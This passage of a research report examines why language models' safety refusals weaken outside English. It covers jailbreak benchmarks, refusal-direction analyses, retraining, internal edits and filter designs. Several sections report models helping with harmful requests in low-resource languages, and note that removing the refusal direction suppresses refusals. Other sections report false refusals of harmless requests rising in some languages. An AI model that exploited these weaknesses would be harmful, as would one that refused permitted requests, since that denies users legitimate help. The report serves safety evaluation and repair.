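Welo Data collected about 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 per model and language, and some of the prompts were harmless. Outside English, the share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models, and by about 15 points or between 6 and 9 points in others. In a last group it rose by less than 6 points, but only because unsafe rates were high in every language, including English, so a small gap between languages can be a sign of a poor model.

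Welo Data also found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, such as Kanuri and Yoruba, than in low-resource Indo-European ones. The rate of unsafe answers rises by a smaller percentage than the odds. For example, if 20% of answers were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, about 29% to 32% would be unsafe in the African ones.

### Models that fail more often in English

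Models can also do worse in English than in other languages. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested 16 models from five families, each at up to four settings for how random its answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests that Deng and colleagues had prepared in English and nine other languages, including Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so answers. English had the highest miss rate in 22 of the 61 configurations.

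| Family | Range of miss rates, all languages | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Grok accounts for most of the reversal. Its configurations let through 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight configurations that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it had not understood the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of the answers they audited. English remained 6 to 9 percentage points worse than the low-resource languages.

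The finding is less reliable for individual models, because the same model can be weakest in English on one set of prompts and not on another. On XSafety, a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is not specific to Grok. Most of the models were small, fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the study provides little evidence about the companies' strongest models.

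### One prompt through the statistical model

A miss rate cannot show whether a failure came from a weak model, a hard language or one badly translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the pupils, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

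P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(safe) is the probability that a model answers a prompt safely in a given language, and σ, as in the filter formula earlier, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model's overall robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for how much better or worse the model does in that language. The prompt's hardness, β, comes from the English results. Language difficulty, γ, is the same for every model and prompt in a language. The prompt-specific gap, τ, is the extra difficulty this prompt has in this language that the other terms don't account for. α sets how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

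In this example, one model receives a request for help with stealing a car, first in English and then in Swahili. The example uses invented values of α = 2, θ = 1.0 and β = 0, and introduces the Swahili terms one at a time.

| Terms included | Calculation | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × (1.0 − 0) = 2.0 | 88% |
| Swahili, with language difficulty γ = 0.3 | 2 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 1.4 | 80% |
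| Adding the model's weakness in Swahili, δ = −0.2 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0 | 73% |
| Adding the gap for this prompt, τ = 0.5 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0 | 50% |

More than half of the fall from 88% to 50% comes from τ, although the split depends on the order in which the terms are added. A developer who saw only the 50% might think the model needed more safety training in Swahili. Seeing the breakdown, they would first check this prompt's translation. If β were high instead, the problem would not be specific to Swahili, because the request would get through in English too.

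The data alone are not enough to separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts that behave much the same in every language and assume that τ is close to zero for these. They also assume that most of the other gaps are small.

This works only if the anchors are stable. The team tested its selection method on simulated data where it knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, in a realistic mixture of directions, 27% of the chosen anchors had gaps. When those gaps all made prompts harder outside English, the figure rose to 60%, which is worse than picking at random. The gaps estimated from the real data split 59 to 41 between harder and easier, well short of that worst case, but this estimate also depends on the anchors. The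 English reversal is better supported because it appears in the raw miss rates.

Unusually hard prompts were still more common in low-resource languages. By the study's criterion, they made up 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons, more than abstract ones like discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so sending each prompt only once may give a misleading result.

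Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the largest gaps coincided with severe mistranslations, including one where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. These were supposedly native translations, so machine translation into 78 languages could well contain more such errors. Culture may account for some of the other large gaps. Of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps, 12 depended on something that did not carry over, such as an American slur or a reference to the FBI.

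The statistical model can also predict results that were not used to fit it. For a language left out of the fitting, it ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. For a new family of language models, it did so 83.4% of the time, slightly below the 86.3% achieved by looking up how often earlier models had failed the same prompt in the same language. Neither method is accurate enough to replace testing a new model.

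### What developers report for current models

Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported minimal differences across seven languages. The headline rates in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 combine the seven languages listed earlier. The model's harmless rate was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt for Anthropic's own chatbot. With that prompt, the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests.

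A combined rate limits how high the miss rate in any one language can be. If the seven languages had equal weight and every miss with the system prompt fell in one language, that language's miss rate would be 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives 37%. The published figures therefore rule out a large gap between languages on this test for people using Anthropic's chatbot, but not for a business that builds a Hindi service on the model without the system prompt. On child safety, where the harmless rate without a system prompt was 99.90%, the limit is 0.7%.

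Some of the misses in these figures are not serious. Anthropic graded conservatively, counting some answers as harmful because of their practical detail even though they discouraged drug use. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs.

The bigger limitation is that all seven languages belong to the top two classes of Joshi and colleagues' scale. Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili, Bengali and Javanese are missing, as is Persian. The figures are consistent with good transfer between languages that have plenty of text, but they don't show whether refusals transfer to the languages where Migone found high failure rates, or to the two where Zhang and colleagues found the most prompt-specific gaps.

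Anthropic ran these tests without the production filters, so they measure the model and its instructions rather than the whole product. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. According to the brief, it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both. If a filter stops a Korean request that the model should have refused, the user is protected, but the developer still needs to know that the model failed.

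Chatbots can fail in Persian in ways that refusal rates would not reveal. In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared English and Persian answers from four platforms. The headline of Israel National News' report, *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), gives the direction of the result but no rate to compare with the miss rates above. Someone who asks about an antisemitic conspiracy theory usually needs an answer that says it is false. A model fails if it politely repeats the theory and, to a lesser degree, if it declines to discuss it. Persian has far more text available than Hausa, so a shortage of text may not be the whole explanation.

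### Why the results disagree

Migone's result and the English reversal conflict partly because the studies count different things. Suppose a model lets through 35 of 100 harmful requests in English and 19 in Bengali, roughly the rates for Grok without reasoning. If 4 of those 19 were among the 65 requests the model handled safely in English, Migone's measure would give 4 out of 65, or about 6%, as the rate at which English safety fails to transfer. Bengali users would still be better protected overall. The measure cannot detect a reversal because it excludes requests that fail only in English.

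Models also differ in the kind of error they make outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English and 11 other languages. One refused too few unsafe prompts outside English. The other refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test containing only harmful prompts would not have detected that rise.

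The choice of prompts can also skew refusal measurements. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so a model could improve its safety score by refusing these. Lemofouet and colleagues report that prompts demanding a fixed answer format raised the number of refusals in 12 Indian languages without preventing harmful help.

The choice of languages can change the result just as much. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the governments' joint test found only a slight lag outside English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested small open models in 14 languages and singled out Yoruba, where Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. An average over all 14 languages could hide rates this high.

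The choice of grader has a smaller but noticeable effect on the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, GPT-4o mini's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same answers. If a grader is stricter in one language than in another, a difference of that size could easily hide a modest gap between the two languages or create a false one.

The grading criterion matters more than the choice of grading model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba and found it less vulnerable than in English, by 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. This appears to contradict the 82.9% in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. The African-language study attributes the apparent safety to poor comprehension, which probably explains the other result too. *Refusal Direction* measured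 whether the model complied, while the African-language study measured whether its answer was harmful. A confused attempt to help can count as compliance even if it contains no usable information.

Protection of this kind would disappear as soon as a model learned better Yoruba, unless its refusals improved at the same time. Such improvement is possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash's vulnerability in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin was almost the same as in English, which the study attributes to safety training that carries over well. For each request in the shopkeeper's Hausa, harmful or harmless, a tester should therefore record whether the model understood it, whether it refused, and whether any help it gave would have worked.

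## Finding why refusals weaken and retraining the model

A model that helps with a harmful request in Hausa may have failed for one of three reasons. It may have misunderstood the request. It may have understood the request, but that understanding didn't trigger a refusal. Or the harm may take a form that its safety training never included, such as a fraud run through a local savings club. A table of miss rates doesn't distinguish between these causes, but each needs a different fix.

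| Cause | What a tester sees | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak understanding | Garbled or irrelevant answers, to harmless requests too | More training text in the language |
| Understanding without refusal | Fluent help with requests that the model refuses in English | Safety examples in the language, or an edit to the model's internals |
| Unfamiliar harm | Failures on localised prompts but not on translated ones | Examples of the local harm, labelled by people who know it |

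Weak understanding is common in small models. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and English, using a language model as the grader. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in the African languages and 74.1 in English. Models' answers were often harmless only because they were too garbled to use. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, scored 86.2 in the African languages and 99.0 in English.

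Training the model on more Hausa, the obvious remedy, can weaken its refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on a new language made models less safe even though the training data was harmless. Developers therefore have to repeat the safety tests after improving a model's Hausa.

The evidence that local detail causes failures is mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared translated prompts with versions that named local groups, events and institutions. Some failures appeared only with the localised prompts, but in one test, seven of the eight open models gave unsafe answers less often, on average, to localised prompts than to translated ones. The localised set is smaller and more selective, so the averages are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that unfamiliar harm explains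 most of the gap.

### The refusal direction

To tell weak understanding from understanding without refusal, researchers look inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text it is reading into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful English prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

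The result, r, is the refusal direction, which points from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that this single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones.

The same subtraction with Swahili prompts gives a second arrow, s. The retained component measures how far s reaches along the English arrow:

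retained component = (r · s) / (r · r) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If r were (4, 0) and s were (1, 3), then r · s would be 4 and r · r would be 16, so the retained component would be 25%. At 100%, going from harmless to harmful prompts would move as far along the English arrow in Swahili as it does in English. A negative value means that harmful prompts lie further towards the English harmless side than harmless prompts in the same language.

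*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 study by Abigail Oppong, P Sam Sahil and colleagues, applied this measure to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. For literal Swahili translations in Llama 3.1 8B, r · s was 4.73 and r · r was 17.32, which gives 27.3%. Part of the loss comes from the angle between the arrows, which has a cosine of 0.46 (1 would mean they point the same way), and the rest comes from the Swahili arrow being only about 59% as long as the English one.

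That was the best result by a wide margin. The retained components for literal translations, all measured at layer 16, were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. Native speakers had also rewritten each prompt to suit their community. This local wording changed the values by about three points at most, while language had a large effect.

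Oppong and colleagues conclude that models often detect a harmful request without passing that information to whatever produces refusals. The measurements support this less firmly than the table suggests. The harmless prompts came from unrelated datasets, including parallel sentences for Twi and a prompt-safety dataset for English. The Twi arrow therefore reflects differences between datasets as well as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A low retained component could mean only that the English and Twi subtractions captured different contrasts. Amharic also breaks into many small tokens, which could distort the activations before the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

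The retained component does not predict behaviour well either. Averaged over the models, the probability of starting with a standard refusal phrase was 3.57% for literal prompts in Hausa and 0.22% in Swahili, yet the retained component was almost zero in Hausa and high only in Swahili. This probability is also a rough measure, because it misses refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language. The main example of understanding without refusal, a Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, is weak too, because the accompanying note records only a limited understanding of the prompt.

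### What intervention experiments add

All of this evidence is correlational. The African-language arrows differ from the English one and the models rarely refuse, but garbled tokens or poor language ability could produce both. An experiment could test whether the difference causes the missing refusals by adding the English arrow to the activations while the model processes a harmful Hausa prompt. If refusals returned, the model would still have a working refusal mechanism that the Hausa prompt had failed to trigger. If they did not, the problem would go beyond a failure to trigger that mechanism.

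Xinpeng Wang and colleagues ran such interventions in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. The arrows were roughly parallel across 14 languages. Adding the English arrow cut Gemma 2 9B's rate of compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues tested, and it was also the exception. They translated the harmful and harmless prompts from the same English sets, so the contrast was the same in every language. Before calculating each arrow, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. This is sensible for finding an arrow that controls refusal, but it removes the prompts that the model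 fails to refuse and makes the arrows look more alike. Oppong and colleagues did not filter prompts this way, and they chose languages with far less data.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, comes closest to the missing experiment by adding the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B's activations while it processed harmful prompts in three more languages.

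| Language | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

At the layer where she made this change, the Bashkir arrow was almost at right angles to the English one, so its retained component there would have been close to zero. Yet adding the English arrow more than halved compliance. The Bashkir signal lined up better with English at layers 35 to 40 than at layer 30, and the Tajik signal did so at layers 20 to 25. A measurement at a single layer, such as layer 16 in the African study, can therefore miss a signal elsewhere in the model, and it cannot show whether a repair will work.

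Ivanova tested one model with machine-translated prompts, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Her results concern harmful requests, and an arrow added to every prompt would block harmless ones too. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) gives separate causal evidence that languages share some of the mechanisms models use for safety. Disabling internal pathways that several languages use for safety made models answer far more harmful requests, while disabling the same number of random pathways made no significant difference.

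### Recognising harm without acting on it

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. But a harmfulness score built from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most low-resource ones. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than their high-resource counterparts, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse, a problem also found in badly calibrated filters.

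Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied that the test was too easy because its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in wording as well as intent. They trained a simple classifier on a model's English activations and tested it in nine other languages, first with easy harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The figures below are for Qwen2.5 7B and give the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

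| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Lookalike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed a similar pattern. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, but separation fell five to ten times as far for Telugu as for the other two. The splitting of words into many tokens explained roughly half of the effect of a language's resource level, although Qwen splits Hindi words about as badly as Amharic ones and Hindi lost little separation.

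Back-translation cannot catch every translation error. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones often depend on an English double meaning, as in a question about "killing" a computer program. A literal translation may lose the harmless meaning and still translate back into perfect English.

The lookalike test suggests that different languages need different repairs. In Swahili, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from similarly worded harmless ones, though imperfectly, so adjusting its refusal threshold should help. The model needs to understand Amharic better first, because it can barely tell the two kinds of request apart in that language and a lower threshold would mostly add false refusals.

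### Training on translated and native-language data

The simplest retraining method is to translate English safety prompts, pair each with a refusal or a helpful answer, and fine-tune the model on the results. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a version that requires few resources. The developers gave an early version of the model a translated safety instruction, had it answer harmful prompts, and then trained on its answers, which made up 3% of the fine-tuning mixture. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced harmful answers by 78–89%.

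Neuwinger and colleagues automate more of the work, turning 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages. Their method pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share a sentence frame, which matters because a model trained only on harmful examples can learn to refuse anything with similar wording. They report that training on this data improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal. Speakers of 11 languages, all with safety expertise, agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the supposedly harmless examples could teach a model to help when it should not.

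AfriGuard adds more human checking to translated data. A language model wrote country-specific scenarios in English, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts. Machine translation put them into ten languages, and native speakers corrected and labelled them. Azime and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on 46,306 examples from this data and a larger synthetic set. Each run used a single GPU and went through the examples once.

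Tiny Aya Earth gained the most in African languages. Its F1 score for labelling prompts safe or unsafe rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. The score measures recognition rather than refusal, but proper refusals and redirections also replaced many of the model's broken replies. A plain miss rate would understate this improvement because it would count the broken replies as safe.

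The side effects differed by model, so a developer cannot assume that a recipe that works on one model will work on another. Training AfriqueQwen3.5 4B on plain prompts and answers raised its F1 on English prompts from 41.8% to 82.0%, but made it worse at naming the type of harm. Azime and colleagues also trained models to write a safety label and category before each answer. This format improved Tiny Aya Earth's answers but made AfriqueQwen's worse, even in English.

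Developers can also train on preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to two models after researchers had removed their safety training. Before retraining, the models gave harmful answers to 59% and 69% of the test prompts in low-resource languages. Every training mix brought the rate below 10%, including one made up entirely of 2,889 English examples. The balanced mix contained 34,668 examples across 12 languages.

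This is good evidence that English training can transfer, but stripping a model may leave behind much of what it had learned about harm in those languages. Restoring refusals is probably easier than creating them. Qwen3 8B shows how badly transfer can go. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives these rates of harmful answers on MultiJail:

| Language | Before | After training on single answers | After DPO |
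|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| Javanese | 20% | 36% | 23% |
| Swahili | 95% | 96% | 95% |

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* took its training prompts from XSafety, which includes Bengali but not Javanese or Swahili. Both methods reduced harmful answers on average across the eight languages other than English and Chinese, but that average hid the rise in Javanese.

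Preference data from native speakers should suit local harms better, but it is expensive and scarce. Azime and colleagues needed 30 annotators and 10 language coordinators to check about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages, without comparing answers. In the Aya 23 experiment on global and local harms, GPT-4 rather than native speakers compared the answers. Careful selection can reduce the data a developer needs. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Paul and colleagues in which 40,000 filtered Hindi examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones.

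### Objectives that align languages

A developer can change what the training rewards instead of collecting examples in every language. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues is a useful guide to these methods. Zhao and colleagues' MPO trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in the one it handles best. Bu and colleagues add a penalty when the model's internal representations of translations of the same prompt point in different directions. Their method needs translated prompts but no answers in the new languages.

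Retraining can require only modest computing power. *LASA* (2026), which also aligns meanings across languages, trained on English, Chinese and Korean using four GPUs and tested the result in ten languages. The largest gain in the review was in Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore, where Lim and colleagues cut toxic output by 99%. They first trained on good answers, then used a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, rather than matched pairs of answers. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, though, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work as well in Hausa.

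Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger one can make it easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues, in work that the review covers, trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on filtered data improved resistance to attacks overall, but training on unfiltered data raised the success rate of attacks by as much as 16.6 percentage points because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous. Developers who generate training answers with another model should remove ambiguous refusals first.

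### Editing the model's internals

Aziz and colleagues repaired refusals without retraining the model. They built a small classifier from activations in ten high-resource languages, then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier judges a prompt harmful, and removes it when the classifier judges the prompt harmless. Generation took only 0.7–2.2% longer.

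| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86.2% → 96.7% | 1.0% → 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Sinhala | 40.9% → 64.2% | 4.8% → 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Sinhala | 41.4% → 74.7% | 11.6% → 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Amharic | 4.4% → 32.2% | 5.4% → 10.4% |
| Average, three models and six languages | 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.8% → 12.7% |

The trade-off was worse in some cases than the average suggests. In Sinhala, Qwen's false refusals more than doubled, to a quarter of harmless requests. False refusals may be more common than these tests show, because the harmless prompts were the easy kind that Balani and Panda criticise. *PatchBench* (2026) argues that anyone who edits a model this way should test it on harmless prompts that resemble the repaired failure in wording or structure.

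A wrong classification can also leave users less protected than before, because the system then removes the signal that might have produced a refusal. The method reduced Llama's refusals of harmful Khmer requests from 44.8% to 25.3% when it had no target-language examples, but raised them to 58.2% when it did.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were classifier errors, which more or better calibration examples might fix. Of the harmful requests that Qwen failed to refuse, 68% had already received the added signal, so Qwen needs retraining.

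Other edits change the model's weights permanently. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) adjusts a small set of weights without ordinary training and reports the clearest safety gains in low-resource languages and small models. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe Soteria, which steers components linked to harmful output in a particular language, and a method that transplants layers from a safer model. Sparse weight editing largely preserved scores in maths and general knowledge, but those scores don't measure whether a model refuses ordinary questions from users such as pharmacists. All these edits require access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model cannot use them.

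### Whether retraining is enough

Lucas and colleagues argue that retraining alone cannot close the gap. Many forms of preference training use a reward model to score answers, and the chatbot learns from those scores. According to the studies they cite, multilingual reward models pick the better answer 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49–50% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. If the scores are noise, more training on them will not teach a model when to refuse in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

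They propose building safety into the initial training on text and giving affected communities a say in what counts as harm. Each proposal needs its own evidence because the problems they address can occur separately. A lack of Hausa text might require a different mix of initial training data even if everyone agreed about harm, and a model with perfect Hausa could still enforce rules that Hausa speakers reject.

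The case for early intervention is weaker than Lucas and colleagues suggest. Their main evidence is the 78–89% reduction in Aya, which they attribute to pre-training. But *Aya Model* describes the safety examples as part of fine-tuning, so the result supports the kind of later training that they consider inadequate. They also say that their hypothesis would fail if multilingual preference training matched Aya's gains without a change to pre-training. But Aya did not change pre-training for safety either, so it cannot serve as the benchmark for pre-training. DPO avoids the reward-model problem because it learns directly from the answer pairs.

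They also point out that one base model produced harmful answers at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages before safety training (77.4% and 80.4%), and at very different rates afterwards (35.6% and 57.0%). The gap therefore began during safety training, but these figures do not explain why that training transferred badly to low-resource languages. A base model has not learned to refuse in any language, so the similar rates before training do not show that it understood the requests equally well.

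Lucas and colleagues' own experiment used English dialects, which avoids problems with translation. Twenty safety classifiers were on average 15.7 percentage points less accurate across 50 dialects than in standard American English. Training on dialect examples cut the overall difference to 0.2 points or less, but miss rates stayed 5.6 to 6.4 points higher for six dialect communities. Lucas and colleagues take these remaining gaps as proof that later training cannot fully compensate for the initial data, but the experiment leaves open whether more examples from those six communities would close them.

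Retraining has failed badly where a model didn't know the language or the training left it out, as with Qwen3 in Swahili. Better initial training would probably help in those cases. In other cases, results from Ivanova and from Aziz and colleagues suggest that models often have a usable signal that developers can strengthen after initial training.

The argument for community involvement is stronger, because the quality of training depends on the quality of the labels. When native speakers reviewed AfriGuard's machine-written scenarios, they gave good plausibility ratings to about 99% or more of them in nine of the ten language groups, but to only 85% in Wolof. The disagreement over the examples that Neuwinger and colleagues labelled harmless also supports involving communities. More training on those examples would reinforce the labelling errors, which a translation check would not find.

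A community involved in the work can also limit or refuse the use of its data. Lucas and colleagues suggest letting communities allow research on their language data but forbid commercial use, and cite Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that kept control of its data. A developer may therefore have to improve a defence with less data than it wanted.

None of these studies isolates how much community involvement improves a model. Researchers could measure this by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of examples, one on examples translated from English and the other on examples chosen and labelled by local speakers. A separate group of speakers would judge both copies' responses to harmful and harmless requests. If the copy trained on translations handled local harms as well as the other, developers could ask speakers to spend their time checking labels and results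 instead.

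## Choosing a filter that works in many languages

A business that rents a closed model cannot retrain it but can put its own filter around it. Four filter designs are common.

| Design | Data it needs | Delay | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then classify | English labels and a good translator | Two steps, one after the other | A translation of every message | The harm disappears in translation |
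| One classifier trained on many languages | Labelled examples in every language, usually translated | One step | Moderate, depending on model size | Poor results in some languages on its official list |
| One classifier trained on representative languages | Labelled examples in about a dozen languages | One very short step | Lowest | Misses local harms |
| A model that reads a written policy | A policy and perhaps a few examples | Longest, especially if it writes reasons | Highest | Verdicts that change with the policy's language |

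Most comparisons of filters report F1, which depends on the threshold, or AUC, which does not. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a filter scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Suppose a filter gives two harmful messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful message scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A filter with a high AUC can still classify messages poorly if its threshold is badly set.

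### Translating into English first

In this design, a program translates the Hausa message into English, an English classifier scores the translation, and the system compares the score with a threshold. The developer needs no labelled Hausa data. Checking the chatbot's answers this way is slower, because the translation program usually needs a whole sentence before it can start.

The main evidence for translating text into English before classifying it comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities. The study used posts and comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, in 17 languages. For each language, it compared the best pairing of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that worked on the original text. Translating first gave the higher AUC in 13 of the 16 languages where the direct classifier had trained on a different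 kind of data from the test data, but in only three of the seven languages where it had trained on the same kind.

| Language | Original text | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The 13 wins include Telugu, Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam, but both methods did worse than guessing in all four languages, so those wins are no reason to translate.

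A second test used Llama 3.1 8B as the translator. In six of seven low-resource languages, the model was more accurate when it judged the English translation than when it judged the original. An English classifier was more accurate than the model at judging the translations, again in six of the seven languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as showing that translating first works better for most low-resource languages.

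That is the best evidence available, but it is shaky. The seven languages with the least web text in the study are Amharic, Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Hebrew and Hindi, and both methods had an AUC below 0.5 in all of them except Amharic. Five of those six came from a single dataset, so the problem may be the labels or how the researchers read them. In Amharic, the AUC was 0.99 after translation, against 0.88 for a classifier trained on the same dataset. The study also found that translation helps more when a language has more text and better translators. A developer working in Hausa therefore has the least reason to expect this method to work, despite needing it most.

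Translation can also remove what makes a text harmful. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about picking a lock that came back from Hindi as a question about opening one. An English filter would have flagged the original and passed the translation. Slurs often have no English equivalent, and people avoiding moderation misspell words in ways a translator may not recognise. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Shukla and colleagues in which harms made up of several elements often changed meaning in translation.

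A chat model with safety training may refuse to translate a toxic message. The classifier then receives the refusal instead of a translation and will probably score it as harmless. When the Meta team trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, it refused less often in every language, and detection improved in 11 of the 17, mostly those with plenty of available text. Dedicated translation services avoid the problem. Joshi and colleagues chose Google's partly because it does not refuse harmful text.

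### Training one classifier on many languages

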